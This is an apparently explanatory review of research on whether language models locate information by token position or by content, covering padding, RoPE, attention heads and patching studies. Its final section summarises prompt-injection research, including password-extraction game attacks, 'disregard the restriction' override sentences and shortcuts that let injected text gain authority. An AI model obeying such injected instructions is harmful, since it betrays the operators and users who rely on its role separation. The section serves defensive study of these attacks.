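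Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured this effect in classifiers of sentiment, topic and emotion. With models built like GPT-2, which has a learned position table, changing the padded width changed 20.1% of 176,778 predicted labels. With BERT-style models padded on the right, where the tokens' positions don't move, it changed none. Left padding alone doesn't change the labels, since a left-padded Qwen3 model with RoPE also kept all 29,463 of its labels. The effect disappeared when Kasa and colleagues numbered the real tokens from 0 regardless of the padding, in both training and use, and returned when they forced the old numbering back onto those models.

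Because no filler text was added, this shows that the position numbers caused the changes. It doesn't show that the classifiers relied on sentiment appearing in a particular place, because the shifted texts may again have landed on position vectors that training had adjusted little or not at all. A model's labels can also be stable because it gives every text the same one. Kasa and colleagues fine-tuned fifteen pretrained GPT-2 models with the old numbering and switched to the new numbering only in use. Almost no labels then changed with the width, but five of the models now gave every text the same label.

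RoPE models pass this test by construction. Kasa and colleagues prove that if a model uses position only through the distances between tokens, and the mask hides the padding, shifting all positions by the same amount leaves its output unchanged, apart from rounding. Most current language models use RoPE, so a prompt's position can affect them only through the text before it and the distances to that text. Yudin's collapse occurred in a model with a learned position table, so it shouldn't be used to predict how RoPE models will behave.

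Among older models with learned tables, the damage varies. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) found that such models, across several families and sizes, do noticeably worse when a sentence starts at a later position number. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that GPT-2's most likely next word stayed the same under moderate shifts, although GPT-2 was less stable than models with RoPE. The two results are compatible, because a shift can lower a model's accuracy on harder questions without changing its most likely next word. Training with shifted position numbers can also reduce the damage. In *SHAPE* (2021), the scores of translation models trained this way dropped much less than those of models with ordinary numbering when the first of ten sentences moved to the end.

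### Familiar sums in a wider layout

Padding numbers with leading zeros also changes the layout. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny one-layer model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written like 49+07=056. The model got 92% of them right, but only 0.08% when the same sums were written in a three-digit layout, like 049+007=0056. It had already seen every sum, so more data in the old layout could not have helped, unlike in the phase transition described earlier, where more data did change the outcome.

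There is no filler here, and most of the text is in positions used in training, but those positions have new roles. The third character, for example, was a plus sign in training and is now a units digit. Untrained position vectors may still contribute, since the last three digits of the answer are in positions that no training text reached. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model predicts two of the four answer digits before reading anything in those untrained positions, yet it got only 20% of the characters right even when given the correct preceding ones.

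Shintani also tried encodings designed for arithmetic, such as one that couples digits of the same significance. Some of them raised the share of correct characters to about a third, but whole-answer accuracy never exceeded 0.02%. Adding the same 10,000 sums in the new layout to the training data did work, raising accuracy there to 44%. However, accuracy in the old layout fell from 92% to 59%, perhaps because the model is so small.

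Genuine three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, such as 241+320, still scored 0%. In the training sums, the hundreds digit is 1 exactly when the tens column carries, so a model can treat it as a flag for the carry. Shintani found that the model preferred the flag value to the correct digit. Adding examples chosen to contradict the flag rule reversed this preference, but adding the same amount of ordinary data did not. Accuracy was still below 5%, because the model now got most of the upper digits right but paired them with the wrong lower digits. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the type of sum. The layout failure had hidden these other failures, so fixing it alone would have left the model unable to add larger numbers.

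### Which positional patterns extend to longer texts

Longer texts dilute attention across more tokens, even when nothing else goes wrong. The bonus of 2 that gave the right token 0.79 of the attention among three tokens gives it only 0.32 among 17 and 0.07 among 100. This affects position-keyed and content-keyed heads equally. A model can offset the dilution with larger scores, but it learns its scores on texts of the training length.

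Position-keyed heads have further limits that depend on the encoding. Han and colleagues fit the position scores of a single head to a task at length 20, apply the same scores to longer texts, and count how often the highest score falls on the right token. If the encoding uses only distance and the position score is highest at a single distance c, the head always attends to the token c places back once the text is long enough to contain one. It is then right exactly when the task requires distance c.

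From this they derive two conditions for such a head to extend to new lengths. The required distance must be the same at all but a vanishing share of the new positions, and the encoding must be able to put the peak at that distance. Attending to the previous token meets both conditions under RoPE. Copying the first half of a text into the second half does not, because the required distance is half the length of the text and so changes with it. A head with its peak at distance 10 can copy texts of 19 or 20 tokens, but not longer ones.

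A learned table, by contrast, can still find a token at a fixed place when texts get longer, but fails to find one at a fixed distance, as in the earlier copying experiment. Han and colleagues checked this with one-layer, one-head models trained on texts of 10 to 20 tokens and tested on texts of 60, where guessing gives about 8%. On the previous-token task, RoPE scored 87% and the learned table 8%. When the target was the token at place 5, the learned table scored 100% and RoPE 16%, though the RoPE model had not managed that task at the training lengths either.

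Training can miss a solution that exists. With sinusoidal encoding, an older scheme that represents each position by fixed waves, some setting of the head finds the previous token at any length. A head fitted at length 20 doesn't learn that setting, and is right at 45% of the new positions at length 60 and 34% at length 128. Short texts don't determine which setting the head learns, just as a fixed format doesn't determine whether a model learns to use position or content.

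The theory covers one head that ignores content, and both content and extra layers can overcome its limits. Han and colleagues show this with a task that calls for an induction head and that no purely positional rule can solve. Two-layer models learned the task, but at length 60 they scored 84% with ALiBi, 43% with RoPE and 27% with a learned table, which had scored 99% at the training lengths. An induction head matches on content, but its step to the following token is positional. A mechanism that selects by content can therefore still fail at new lengths if one of its parts depends on position.

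### Counting places and matching letters

The number and letter tasks of Urrutia and colleagues compare the two mechanisms directly, since only the number task needs positional heads. The jumps and matches described earlier come down to two operations, which a layer applies at every place at once:

- *Index* (number task): a place containing the number m looks m places back. If it finds a letter there, it takes over that letter. Otherwise it stays as it is.
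- *Retrieval* (letter task): a pair of letters looks for the earlier pair that starts with its own second letter, and takes over that pair. The pair gd leads to dc, and dc leads to c2, which is the answer.

A chain of four links takes four rounds of either operation, and the remaining layers preserve the answer. During training, the model learned the number task link by link, because each extra link needed another positional head. It learned letter chains of all lengths at nearly the same time, when a symbolic head formed in the last layer.

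To see how each operation copes with length, Urrutia and colleagues build it from a single attention head with one pair of RoPE dimensions, which turns by an angle θ per token. Index works like the previous-token head described earlier, except that the query of a place containing m is rotated in advance by m steps instead of one. The score of place j, seen from place n, is then

cos((n − j − m) × θ)

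This equals 1 exactly m places back, but a cosine repeats. With θ = 0.8 radians, close to what the trained model uses in its second layer, it repeats about every 7.85 tokens. A place 8 tokens from the correct one scores 0.993, and a place 55 tokens from the correct one scores 0.9998.

Retrieval gives each letter its own direction, with the directions evenly spaced around a circle. The score is highest when the directions of the wanted letter and the found letter match. A slow RoPE pair barely disturbs this match. In the letter-task model, the average rotation speed was about 0.01 radians per token in the second layer and 0.003 in the third.

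Urrutia and colleagues measure the effect with a quantity called *discrepancy*, the largest gap that a head can produce between its highest and second-highest score on inputs of a given length. At zero, the head can't tell the right token from its closest rival. They prove these upper limits for length n, where ω is the angle between neighbouring letters:

index: the smaller of 1 − cos θ and 2π²/n²

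retrieval: 1 − cos(ω − nθ)

The term 2π²/n² arises because more positions share the same circle as a text grows, so at least one wrong position must lie within 1/n of a turn of the right direction, whatever the speed. The limit for index is 0.07 at the training length of 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100 tokens. For retrieval with eight letters and θ = 0.0027, the limit falls only from 0.26 to 0.13 over the same increase in length.

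Urrutia and colleagues tested the trained models by adding tokens at the far end of the text, beyond the answer. The answer was no further away than before, and the models could have ignored the added tokens. The letter-task model stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, while the number-task model hardly generalized to longer texts.

The theory predicts which task extends better, but not how far. With the values above, the limit for retrieval reaches zero at about 290 tokens, but the trained model still did well at that length. A real head combines many rotation speeds, which can break ties left by a single speed. This also helps reconcile the failure on the number task with Han and colleagues' finding that, with RoPE, attending a fixed distance back extends to longer texts. Attending five places back requires one peak in one layer. The number task requires a different peak for each number from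 1 to 16, and up to four jumps in a row, so small errors have more chances to change the answer. Position-keyed mechanisms can therefore extend to longer texts in some cases.

Urrutia and colleagues gave simplified versions of both tasks, with a single link, to three commercial models. The prompts explained the rule and gave examples, and the models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy on the number task, then on the letter task.

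| Items in the list | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87%, 98% | 56%, 95% | 34%, 89% |
| 32 | 45%, 99% | 23%, 96% | 15%, 88% |
| 100 | 8%, 85% | 7%, 66% | 6%, 86% |
| 300 | 6%, 40% | 4%, 50% | 5%, 80% |

The gap is large and in the same direction in all three models, but part of it comes from the study's design. Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at 16 items, which excluded GPT 4.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek v4 Pro, but set no such requirement for the number task. A longer list can also require a longer count in the number task, whereas for the small models the answer stayed equally close. Accuracy also doesn't show how a model finds its answer. A model that miscounts at 100 items may have a positional head that can't distinguish neighbouring positions at that distance, or it may have no counting head.

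## How can one tell which a large language model uses?

Researchers have two main ways to find out how a pretrained model selects information. They can move parts of the input and check whether a head's attention stays on the same position or follows the content, or they can change the model's internal state and check what happens to the answer.

### Swapping blocks of the input

The formal definitions of positional and symbolic heads cover every possible reordering of the input, which is far too many to try on a real prompt. Urrutia and colleagues therefore turned them into scores based on swapping two blocks at a time. Their prompt lists 256 people and the colours they like, one pair per line, and then asks which colour one of them likes most. The reply already begins "Alice likes the color", so the model has to find the colour while it processes the last token. For each head, the procedure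 has four steps:

1. Run the prompt and record how much attention the last token gives to each line, averaged over the tokens in that line.
2. Swap two lines, run the whole prompt again, and record the attention at the same two places.
3. Compare the two numbers from after the swap with the two from before, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both pairs have the same proportions. This gives the positional score. For the symbolic score, reverse the order of the earlier pair first.
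4. Average over many swaps, giving the most weight to those where the two lines had very different amounts of attention.

For example, the heads that read the three tokens A, B and C have the following scores when B and C are the two blocks.

| Head | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to place 2 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Adds 2 to token B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Adds both bonuses | 0.72 | 0.72 |
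| Attends evenly | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Attention weights can't be negative, so even a purely positional head has a symbolic score above zero. A head that attends to everything equally gets the maximum score on both measures, so a high positional score is weak evidence that a head is positional unless its symbolic score is low.

In Gemma-2-2B, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, while heads in late layers tended to have high symbolic scores. Across all 208 heads the two scores were negatively correlated, as the exclusion principle would suggest. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question was about the first line, but the scores gradually reversed as the question moved to later lines. The scores therefore describe a head on a particular prompt, and a head that looks symbolic on one question may look positional on another. Urrutia and colleagues ran the same analysis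 on two small Llama-3.2 models and two small Qwen2 models.

### The link to rotation speed

A RoPE attention score is a sum over pairs of numbers that rotate at different speeds, so each pair can be scored as if it were a separate head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 128 such pairs per head, the slow pairs behaved symbolically and the moderately fast ones positionally. Barbero and colleagues had seen this pattern in a few heads, and this result extends it to all of them. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports a matching pattern in a Llama model, where heads that attend to the previous token rely mostly on fast-rotating pairs.

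The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means they spread attention almost evenly over the lines. The averaging in step 1 may contribute to this. A pair that turns one radian per token completes a circle in about six tokens, roughly the length of one line, so its peaks and troughs would largely cancel within each block.

In Gemma this link is a correlation, but Urrutia and colleagues also tested it causally in tiny models. They trained one-layer, one-head models, each with a single rotation speed, on lists of 32 tokens. Models with slow rotation failed to return the token at a given place, and models with fast rotation failed to return the number attached to a given symbol. On the position task, the slow models' accuracy fell most for places in the middle of the list and least for those near the ends.

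### What attention patterns leave out

A head can attend strongly to a token and get almost no information about the text from it. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) compared how much attention each position receives with how well a probe, a small classifier trained on internal activations, can predict the text's topic from that position. In one layer of Qwen-2.5-3B, a single position received 99% of a head's attention, but the probe got the topic right only 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. In Mistral-7B, the positions where the probe did best received less than 1% of the attention. An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model's answer depends on what the head read.

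The block-swap scores also share a limitation with the formal definitions, since a late head can count as symbolic even when the mechanism as a whole relies on position. Suppose Alice's line moves from first to fiftieth. The model may work out that Alice is now in the fiftieth line and then look up the fiftieth colour. The head that fetches the colour would get the same high symbolic score if it had matched on Alice's name instead, so an experimenter has to intervene on the model to tell which mechanism it used.

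### One patch, three possible answers

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used activation patching, the copying of internal activations from one run into another, to separate three ways in which a model could retrieve a fact from a list. Their example has two texts, each a list of four clauses followed by a question:

- In the original, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. The question is what Tim loves.
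- In the altered text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. The question is what Ann loves.

The right answers are tea and pie. The researchers run the altered text, save the vector at its last token in a chosen layer, and substitute it for the corresponding vector when they run the original text. The rest of the model then reads from the original list using a pointer the model computed for a different question about a different list, so the answer depends on what that pointer contains.

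| Mechanism | What the copied vector points to | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The clause with Ann in it | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | Still the clause about Tim | tea |

The positional mechanism is position-keyed, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms are content-keyed. The lexical mechanism finds the clause containing the word in the question and returns the word bound to it. The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word.

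A reflexive pointer is useful because of the causal mask. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer, Tim, comes before "tea" in the list. The vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about later words, so the model can't find Tim by looking for a name labelled "tea". But the vector at "tea" can hold information about Tim. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, it holds a pointer to Tim, which the model picks up when it processes "tea" in the question and then uses to retrieve the name.

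The patched model might also answer "pie" because the copied vector contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers changed the altered text so that its answer was "cod", a word that appears nowhere in the original. The patched model did not answer "cod". This is expected if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because it had already retrieved the word by then.

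### Position dominates at the ends of a list

The main experiments used lists of 20 clauses, each linking up to three items, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They built ten tasks and ran all ten on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, but only two on each of the other seven models.

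The results were much the same throughout. When the copied vector pointed to the first or last clause, the patched model nearly always gave the positional answer. When it pointed to a clause in the middle of the list, the model did so in only about 20% of cases. Many of its other answers were lexical or reflexive. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first item in its clause, the lexical mechanism dominated when it was the last, and both contributed when it was the item in between.

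The remaining answers matched none of the three predictions, but they clustered around the clause that the positional mechanism pointed to. So position still affects retrieval in the middle of a list, but imprecisely, and the model often returns something from a neighbouring clause. The content-keyed mechanisms are more precise and can correct this. When the researchers removed the words that the lexical and reflexive pointers referred to, the models relied on position alone and made more of these near misses. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on Gemma-2-2B and also found that the positional mechanism predicts the model's behaviour well at the edges of a list and much worse in the middle.

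These results help explain why earlier work concluded that models retrieve such facts by position. Those studies mostly used lists of two or three items, which have almost no middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the length from 3 to 20 clauses and found that the positional mechanism became steadily less effective in the middle as the lists grew. Because longer lists also contain more tokens, the researchers padded the short lists with filler sentences until all had the same length. The results barely changed, which suggests that the number of items caused the decline.

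### How well does the mixture predict the model?

To describe how the three mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × bell curve centred on clause P + w_lex (if i = L) + w_ref (if i = R)

P, L and R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers point to. The bell curve is narrow when P is near either end of the list and wide when P is in the middle. The researchers estimated the weights and widths from patches on Gemma-2-2B, covering all 8,000 combinations of P, L and R in a 20-clause list. They then tested the formula on held-out combinations.

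They measured the match by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all.

| Version of the formula | Average similarity to the real model |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but position picks out exactly one clause | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal chance for every clause | 0.50 |
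| Exact position only | 0.44 |

The claim that the combined model has 95% agreement with the real one comes from the 0.95 similarity. Each distribution was an average over 150 patches, and averaging removes much of the variation between prompts, so the figure doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. On the same task, Qwen2.5-7B gave similarities of 0.92 to 0.94.

In the table, exact position does worse than guessing because it assigns no probability to near misses. Blurring the position raises the similarity from 0.44 to 0.76, which is more than the lexical and reflexive terms then add. In this model and task, the largest single error in the earlier theories was treating position as precise. A good fit still requires content-keyed retrieval, but removing it reduces the fit less than removing position does.

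*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) addresses the same question through a head's queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares. It separates the part of these vectors that encodes the order of the items from the part that encodes the queried word, then intervenes on each. This combines the two methods, because it changes what a head uses to select a token as well as the information that arrives at the end.

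### Position in a list means order of mention

"Position" in these experiments could mean a token count, a distance or an order. The block swap can't separate them because moving a line changes all three. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) found that the signal mainly follows the order in which the text mentions its facts.

Zhou gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the vector at the last token changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second. Zhou calls the average of this change over many lists an ordinal vector. Adding it to a question about the first fact of a new list, with other names and foods, should make the model answer with that list's second fact. In tests with four facts, such vectors produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random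 vectors of the same length almost never did.

Zhou used sentences with two subjects to test whether the model tracks the order of facts or of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases, the model's state after a question about someone like Carol was closer to the typical state for the second fact than for the third. Zhou also added filler text to separate order from token distance. When the two pointed to different facts, Qwen followed order far more often, though the preference was weaker in Gemma and Llama.

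Zhou also offers a geometric explanation for the blur. In lists of up to eight facts, the internal states for successive facts form a chain in which neighboring states get closer together, so later facts are harder to tell apart. An ordinal vector reached a fact more reliably when that fact's state was farther from the others.

Zhou concludes from these results that language models find a fact by its order of mention and not by the name in the question. That conclusion is stronger than the cross-list experiments can support. They show that a positional signal exists and can control the answer, but they can't detect a lexical mechanism, because a vector taken from lists about other people can't contain a useful pointer to Petra or Freya. The same was true when Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that the lexical pointer needed. Lists that share the same names give better evidence for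 Zhou's conclusion, because there the person in the question explained little about the model's state beyond what order already explained. But those lists had only four facts, and content-keyed retrieval matters most in the middle of longer lists.

### Where absolute position comes from

Most of these models use RoPE, which gives attention access only to the distances between tokens. Their attention still varies with absolute position, and Ruscio and colleagues traced this to two sources.

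The causal mask is one of them. Suppose a head's score depends only on the distance d between two tokens, through some function f. The weight that the token at place i gives to one at place j is then

weight(i, j) = exp f(i − j) / Σ exp f(d), with d running from 0 to i − 1

The numerator depends only on distance, but the sum has one term for every token up to place i. This dilutes attention in longer texts, and later layers could in principle use the dilution to estimate a token's place. The estimate would be good only near the start, because the weight hardly changes between places 100 and 101.

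The other source is the information that earlier layers have added to each token's vector. Part of it comes from the first token. Because of the mask, this token can attend only to itself, so its vectors in every layer depend only on which token it is. Software for Llama and Mistral models normally puts the same beginning-of-text token at the front of every input, which gives the model a fixed reference point there. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that this token's vectors were identical across eight different prompts. These vectors are also about 14 times as long as typical vectors further into the text, and many later heads attend to them.

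Llama-3.2-1B identifies this landmark, the beginning-of-text token, by its content. Moving the token to position 8 made strong attention appear there. Replacing it with a random uncommon word at the front made the strong attention to the front disappear. A content-keyed step therefore helps supply the model with positional information. Qwen-2.5-3B has no such token, and its heads use whatever word comes first.

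To measure the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues calculated the share of variation in attention that absolute position explains after fully accounting for distance. Over the first five tokens, this share was 25% to 31%, depending on the model. Removing the causal mask reduced the share by 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama-3.2-3B and 49% in Mistral, and they attribute the rest to the token vectors. In Llama, then replacing the beginning-of-text token's initial vector with that of a random token removed 40% of the remainder. They did not identify the source of the other 60%. The models were also trained with the mask, so removing it may disrupt more than the intended mechanism.

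The effect is small beyond the first 25 tokens and averages under 2% of the variation over whole texts of 256 tokens, so it probably can't explain how a model distinguishes the ninth fact in a long list from the tenth. It is also consistent with the finding that RoPE models ignore a uniform shift in position numbers, because such a shift changes neither the number of tokens before a given word nor which token comes first.

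### Do tidy lists favour position?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from lists in which every clause has the same form. Each item has an obvious place in the order, which could make position unusually easy to use. In ordinary prose, facts overlap, names recur, and it is often unclear which fact would count as the fourth.

To loosen the format, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the wording of each clause at random from twelve alternatives, so that an object might be "stored in" one box and "left in" another, and the results stayed the same. They also inserted filler sentences between the clauses. Gemma-2-2B's behaviour changed little at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler the lexical mechanism was weaker and the positional one less precise. Positional information had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first item. The share of positional answers still rose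 slightly, because the lexical mechanism had weakened more. Regular spacing therefore did not cause these models' reliance on position.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that an internal index of entities and relations kept its structure when the text was shuffled or altered, and concluded that a repetitive pattern is unlikely to have produced it. Zhou's results suggest that format does affect how well the ordinal vectors work. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, their success rate fell from 84% to 45% in Qwen, from 54% to 42% in Gemma and from 36% to 14% in Llama. Even these paragraphs state one simple fact at a time, so it remains uncertain how much models rely on order in a contract or a long conversation.

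It is much less uncertain that pretrained models contain both kinds of mechanism, and the evidence isn't limited to lists. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) ranked the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 by how far their output on ordinary web text departs from what average attention between words would predict. The top twenty included five heads that pass on the absolute position of the token they attend to, three of which attend to the beginning-of-text token. It also included three induction heads and five heads that earlier research had identified as copying names from the context into the answer.

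## Do models recognise system instructions by their markers or by their place?

Role separation means treating the text in the system message as instructions and the text in the user's message as data. If the system message asks for a French translation and the user's message is "What time is it?", the model should translate the question rather than answer it. Role separation helps defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model should only process, such as an email or a web page.

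In ordinary conversations, a model can recognise system text by its markers (the chat template's special tokens), its usual place at the start, or its content, since system messages tend to contain different kinds of sentences from user messages.

### Refusals that hardly depend on the role

To train models to resist prompt injection, developers often use examples in which the malicious text is always in the user's message. The model may learn to check which message a text is in, or it may only learn what attacks look like. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested which of these had happened in a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) to rank system messages above user messages.

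The researchers wrote 50 cases in ten areas such as finance and law. In each, the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and the user made one of them. The researchers then added a sentence to either the user's message or the system message, telling the model to disregard the restriction. A model that separates roles should give this sentence more weight when it is in the system message.

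| Model | Refusals, sentence in user's message | Refusals, sentence in system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The original model's response depended on the role, while the fine-tuned model's barely did, which suggests that fine-tuning taught it to refuse whenever it sees a sentence that lifts a restriction. The fine-tuned model may still be able to tell the roles apart. A system message that contains both a restriction and a sentence lifting it contradicts itself, so refusing is a defensible response.

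### Training on harmless examples

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so that the model could not learn to recognise them. The examples used 50 system instructions, for tasks such as summarising, translating and checking grammar. GPT-4 wrote user messages that make sense either as data for the task or as a separate request. For example, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical". The fine-tuning adjusted only the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it mainly changed which tokens the attention heads attend to.

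The tests were very different from the training data. The system message was an instruction to grant access only to a user who gives the right password. The user messages came from online games in which players try to trick a language model into granting access without the password or revealing the system message. Before fine-tuning, the model resisted at most 10% of the attempts in each of four test sets. Afterwards it resisted between 33% and 90%. The fine-tuning data contained no attacks, so the model could not have memorised them from it.

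### The task-type shortcut

When Wang and colleagues read the failures, they found that the model would abandon the password check if the user's message asked for a grammar check. Grammar checks resembled the tasks in the training set's system messages, so the model might have been performing familiar kinds of task wherever they appeared.

One test swapped the contents of the system and user messages in held-out examples. A model that relied on markers or place would then treat the former data as its instructions. The fine-tuned model's replies stayed largely the same, so it had learned a content-keyed shortcut, which selected the text that looked like a task.

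Wang and colleagues then added swapped examples to the training data, in which the reply follows the system message whatever it contains. Resistance rose from 33% to 96% on one set of extraction attempts and from 33% to 72% on the attempts to gain access.

### The start-of-text shortcut

After the swapped examples were added, the type of task no longer predicted a message's role, but position still predicted it perfectly because the system message came first in every example. The system message also contained only the key instruction, which defines the task, whereas operators often begin with something else, such as "You are an AI assistant" or background information.

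Wang and colleagues inserted general filler sentences before the key instruction. In their most closely controlled test, the model has to answer "Yes" or "No" depending on whether the user's message contains a password, but the message is written to make it begin with a different word. Without filler, the model was right 100% of the time. The first filler sentences cut its accuracy to below 50%, and adding more lowered it gradually. In one of the four main test sets, the same kind of filler did much less harm after the key instruction than before it.

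The filler sentences are themselves instructions, so the model might have obeyed them instead of the key one. Two further experiments reduced or removed this confound. One inserted meaningless tokens, and the other changed only the position numbers, so that the key instruction was further from the first tokens. In both, the model gradually stopped treating the key instruction as an instruction as the distance grew. The second experiment shows that position has an effect of its own. This is consistent with the finding that RoPE models ignore a uniform shift, because the first tokens kept their position numbers and so the shift was not uniform. But the decline was gradual, while the first filler sentences caused an abrupt drop, so distance probably explains only part of that drop.

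Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gives the most authority to the text nearest the start and roughly equal authority to everything after it, including the user's message. They suspect that this shortcut is easy to learn because pretrained models already mark the first tokens strongly, while chat markers are rare in pretraining data. Ruscio and colleagues found that many heads in Llama attend to the beginning-of-text token, which fits this guess.

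Training data with attacks in a fixed place can produce a related shortcut. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama-3 model fine-tuned with StruQ, a published defence against prompt injection, refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Li and colleagues attribute this to defence data in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. Their test isolates position less well than changing the position numbers does, because the second question is also an extra request, which StruQ trains models to ignore.

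### A gap in the position numbers

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues mark the boundary between the two messages in the position numbers. If the last system token has number k, the first user token gets number k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. With d = 512 and a system message that ends at position 8, the user's message starts at 521. The order within each message stays the same, so under RoPE the distances inside a message don't change, while every distance between a system token and a user token grows by 512. The software that prepares the prompt adds the gap, so nothing a user writes can remove it.

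They tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out harmless examples, which was 512 for Llama. The table shows the share of attempts from two games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust, that the Llama model resisted.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | Original examples | Original examples with gap | Swapped examples added, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
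| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

With the original examples, the gap helped in three of the four sets. In the fourth, the score fell by about six of 114 attempts. On Gemma-2-9B, for which Wang and colleagues had to add a system role to the template, the gap raised the two Tensor Trust scores from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. The Gandalf scores were already at 99% or more. When they trained the embeddings of the template's markers instead, the Llama scores changed by at most three points.

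They also combined the gap with the swapped examples and repeated the filler test. The models with the gap did better than those without it on every type of attempt, for both Llama and Gemma, and better than models that had seen filler in training.

The gap had little measured effect on ordinary performance. On ordinary password checks, Llama's accuracy was 98% without the gap and 96% with a gap of 512, and Gemma's stayed at 100%. On general instructions, the gap did not move the models' replies further from those of the original model. Wang and colleagues say the gap improves robustness without reducing performance, but they tested only one system message followed by one user message. A long conversation has many boundaries, and a model that had learned to treat everything beyond about 500 positions as data would wrongly treat the end of a system message several thousand tokens long as data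 too.

The gap also doesn't teach the model to read the markers. It replaces an unreliable positional clue with a more reliable one.

### Is it futile to patch shortcuts one at a time?

Wang and colleagues argue that finding a shortcut and adding data to counter it leads to an endless cycle, because new shortcuts will probably emerge in any training set-up. This happened once in their own experiments, where they found the start-of-text shortcut after they had dealt with the task-type one.

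In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations in which the user, the assistant and external tools each tend to use different words. At first the model identified the sender of a message by its words. Further training on messages with misleading words corrected this, but the model then relied on role names that seemed to be at the start of a message. It no longer distinguished real special tokens from ordinary text imitating them, though it had resisted such imitations before the extra training. In Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuning against misleading content gave little protection against imitated markers, and fine-tuning against imitated markers gave none against misleading content.

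Yet the patches worked well in Wang and colleagues' own experiments. Adding swapped examples did at least as well as adding the gap on all four test sets, and far better on the two hardest. Training with filler before the key instruction also reduced the start-of-text shortcut, though less than the gap did. Their results support using the gap together with varied data, but don't show that it can replace varied data.

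Even with the patches, the system message came first in every training set, so a model never had to use the markers to tell it from other text. The most direct counterexample would be a system message in another place. Training on such examples would penalise a purely positional rule, but Wang and colleagues did not try it.

### System text away from the start

Two 2026 studies tested system text in other places, using already trained models. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to recognise the internal effect of role markers in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. They trained the probes on the same web text at the same positions inside each kind of marker, so the probes could not learn to rely on content or position. They then removed all markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system message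 at token 100.

The unmarked text at the beginning got a system probability close to 100%, while the real system message got about 5%. In this model, an early position affects the internal signal for "system" more than the system markers do. Comparing this signal with the one for "user" also helped predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. Ye and colleagues tested position in only one model, and they note that training on system prompts differs a lot between models.

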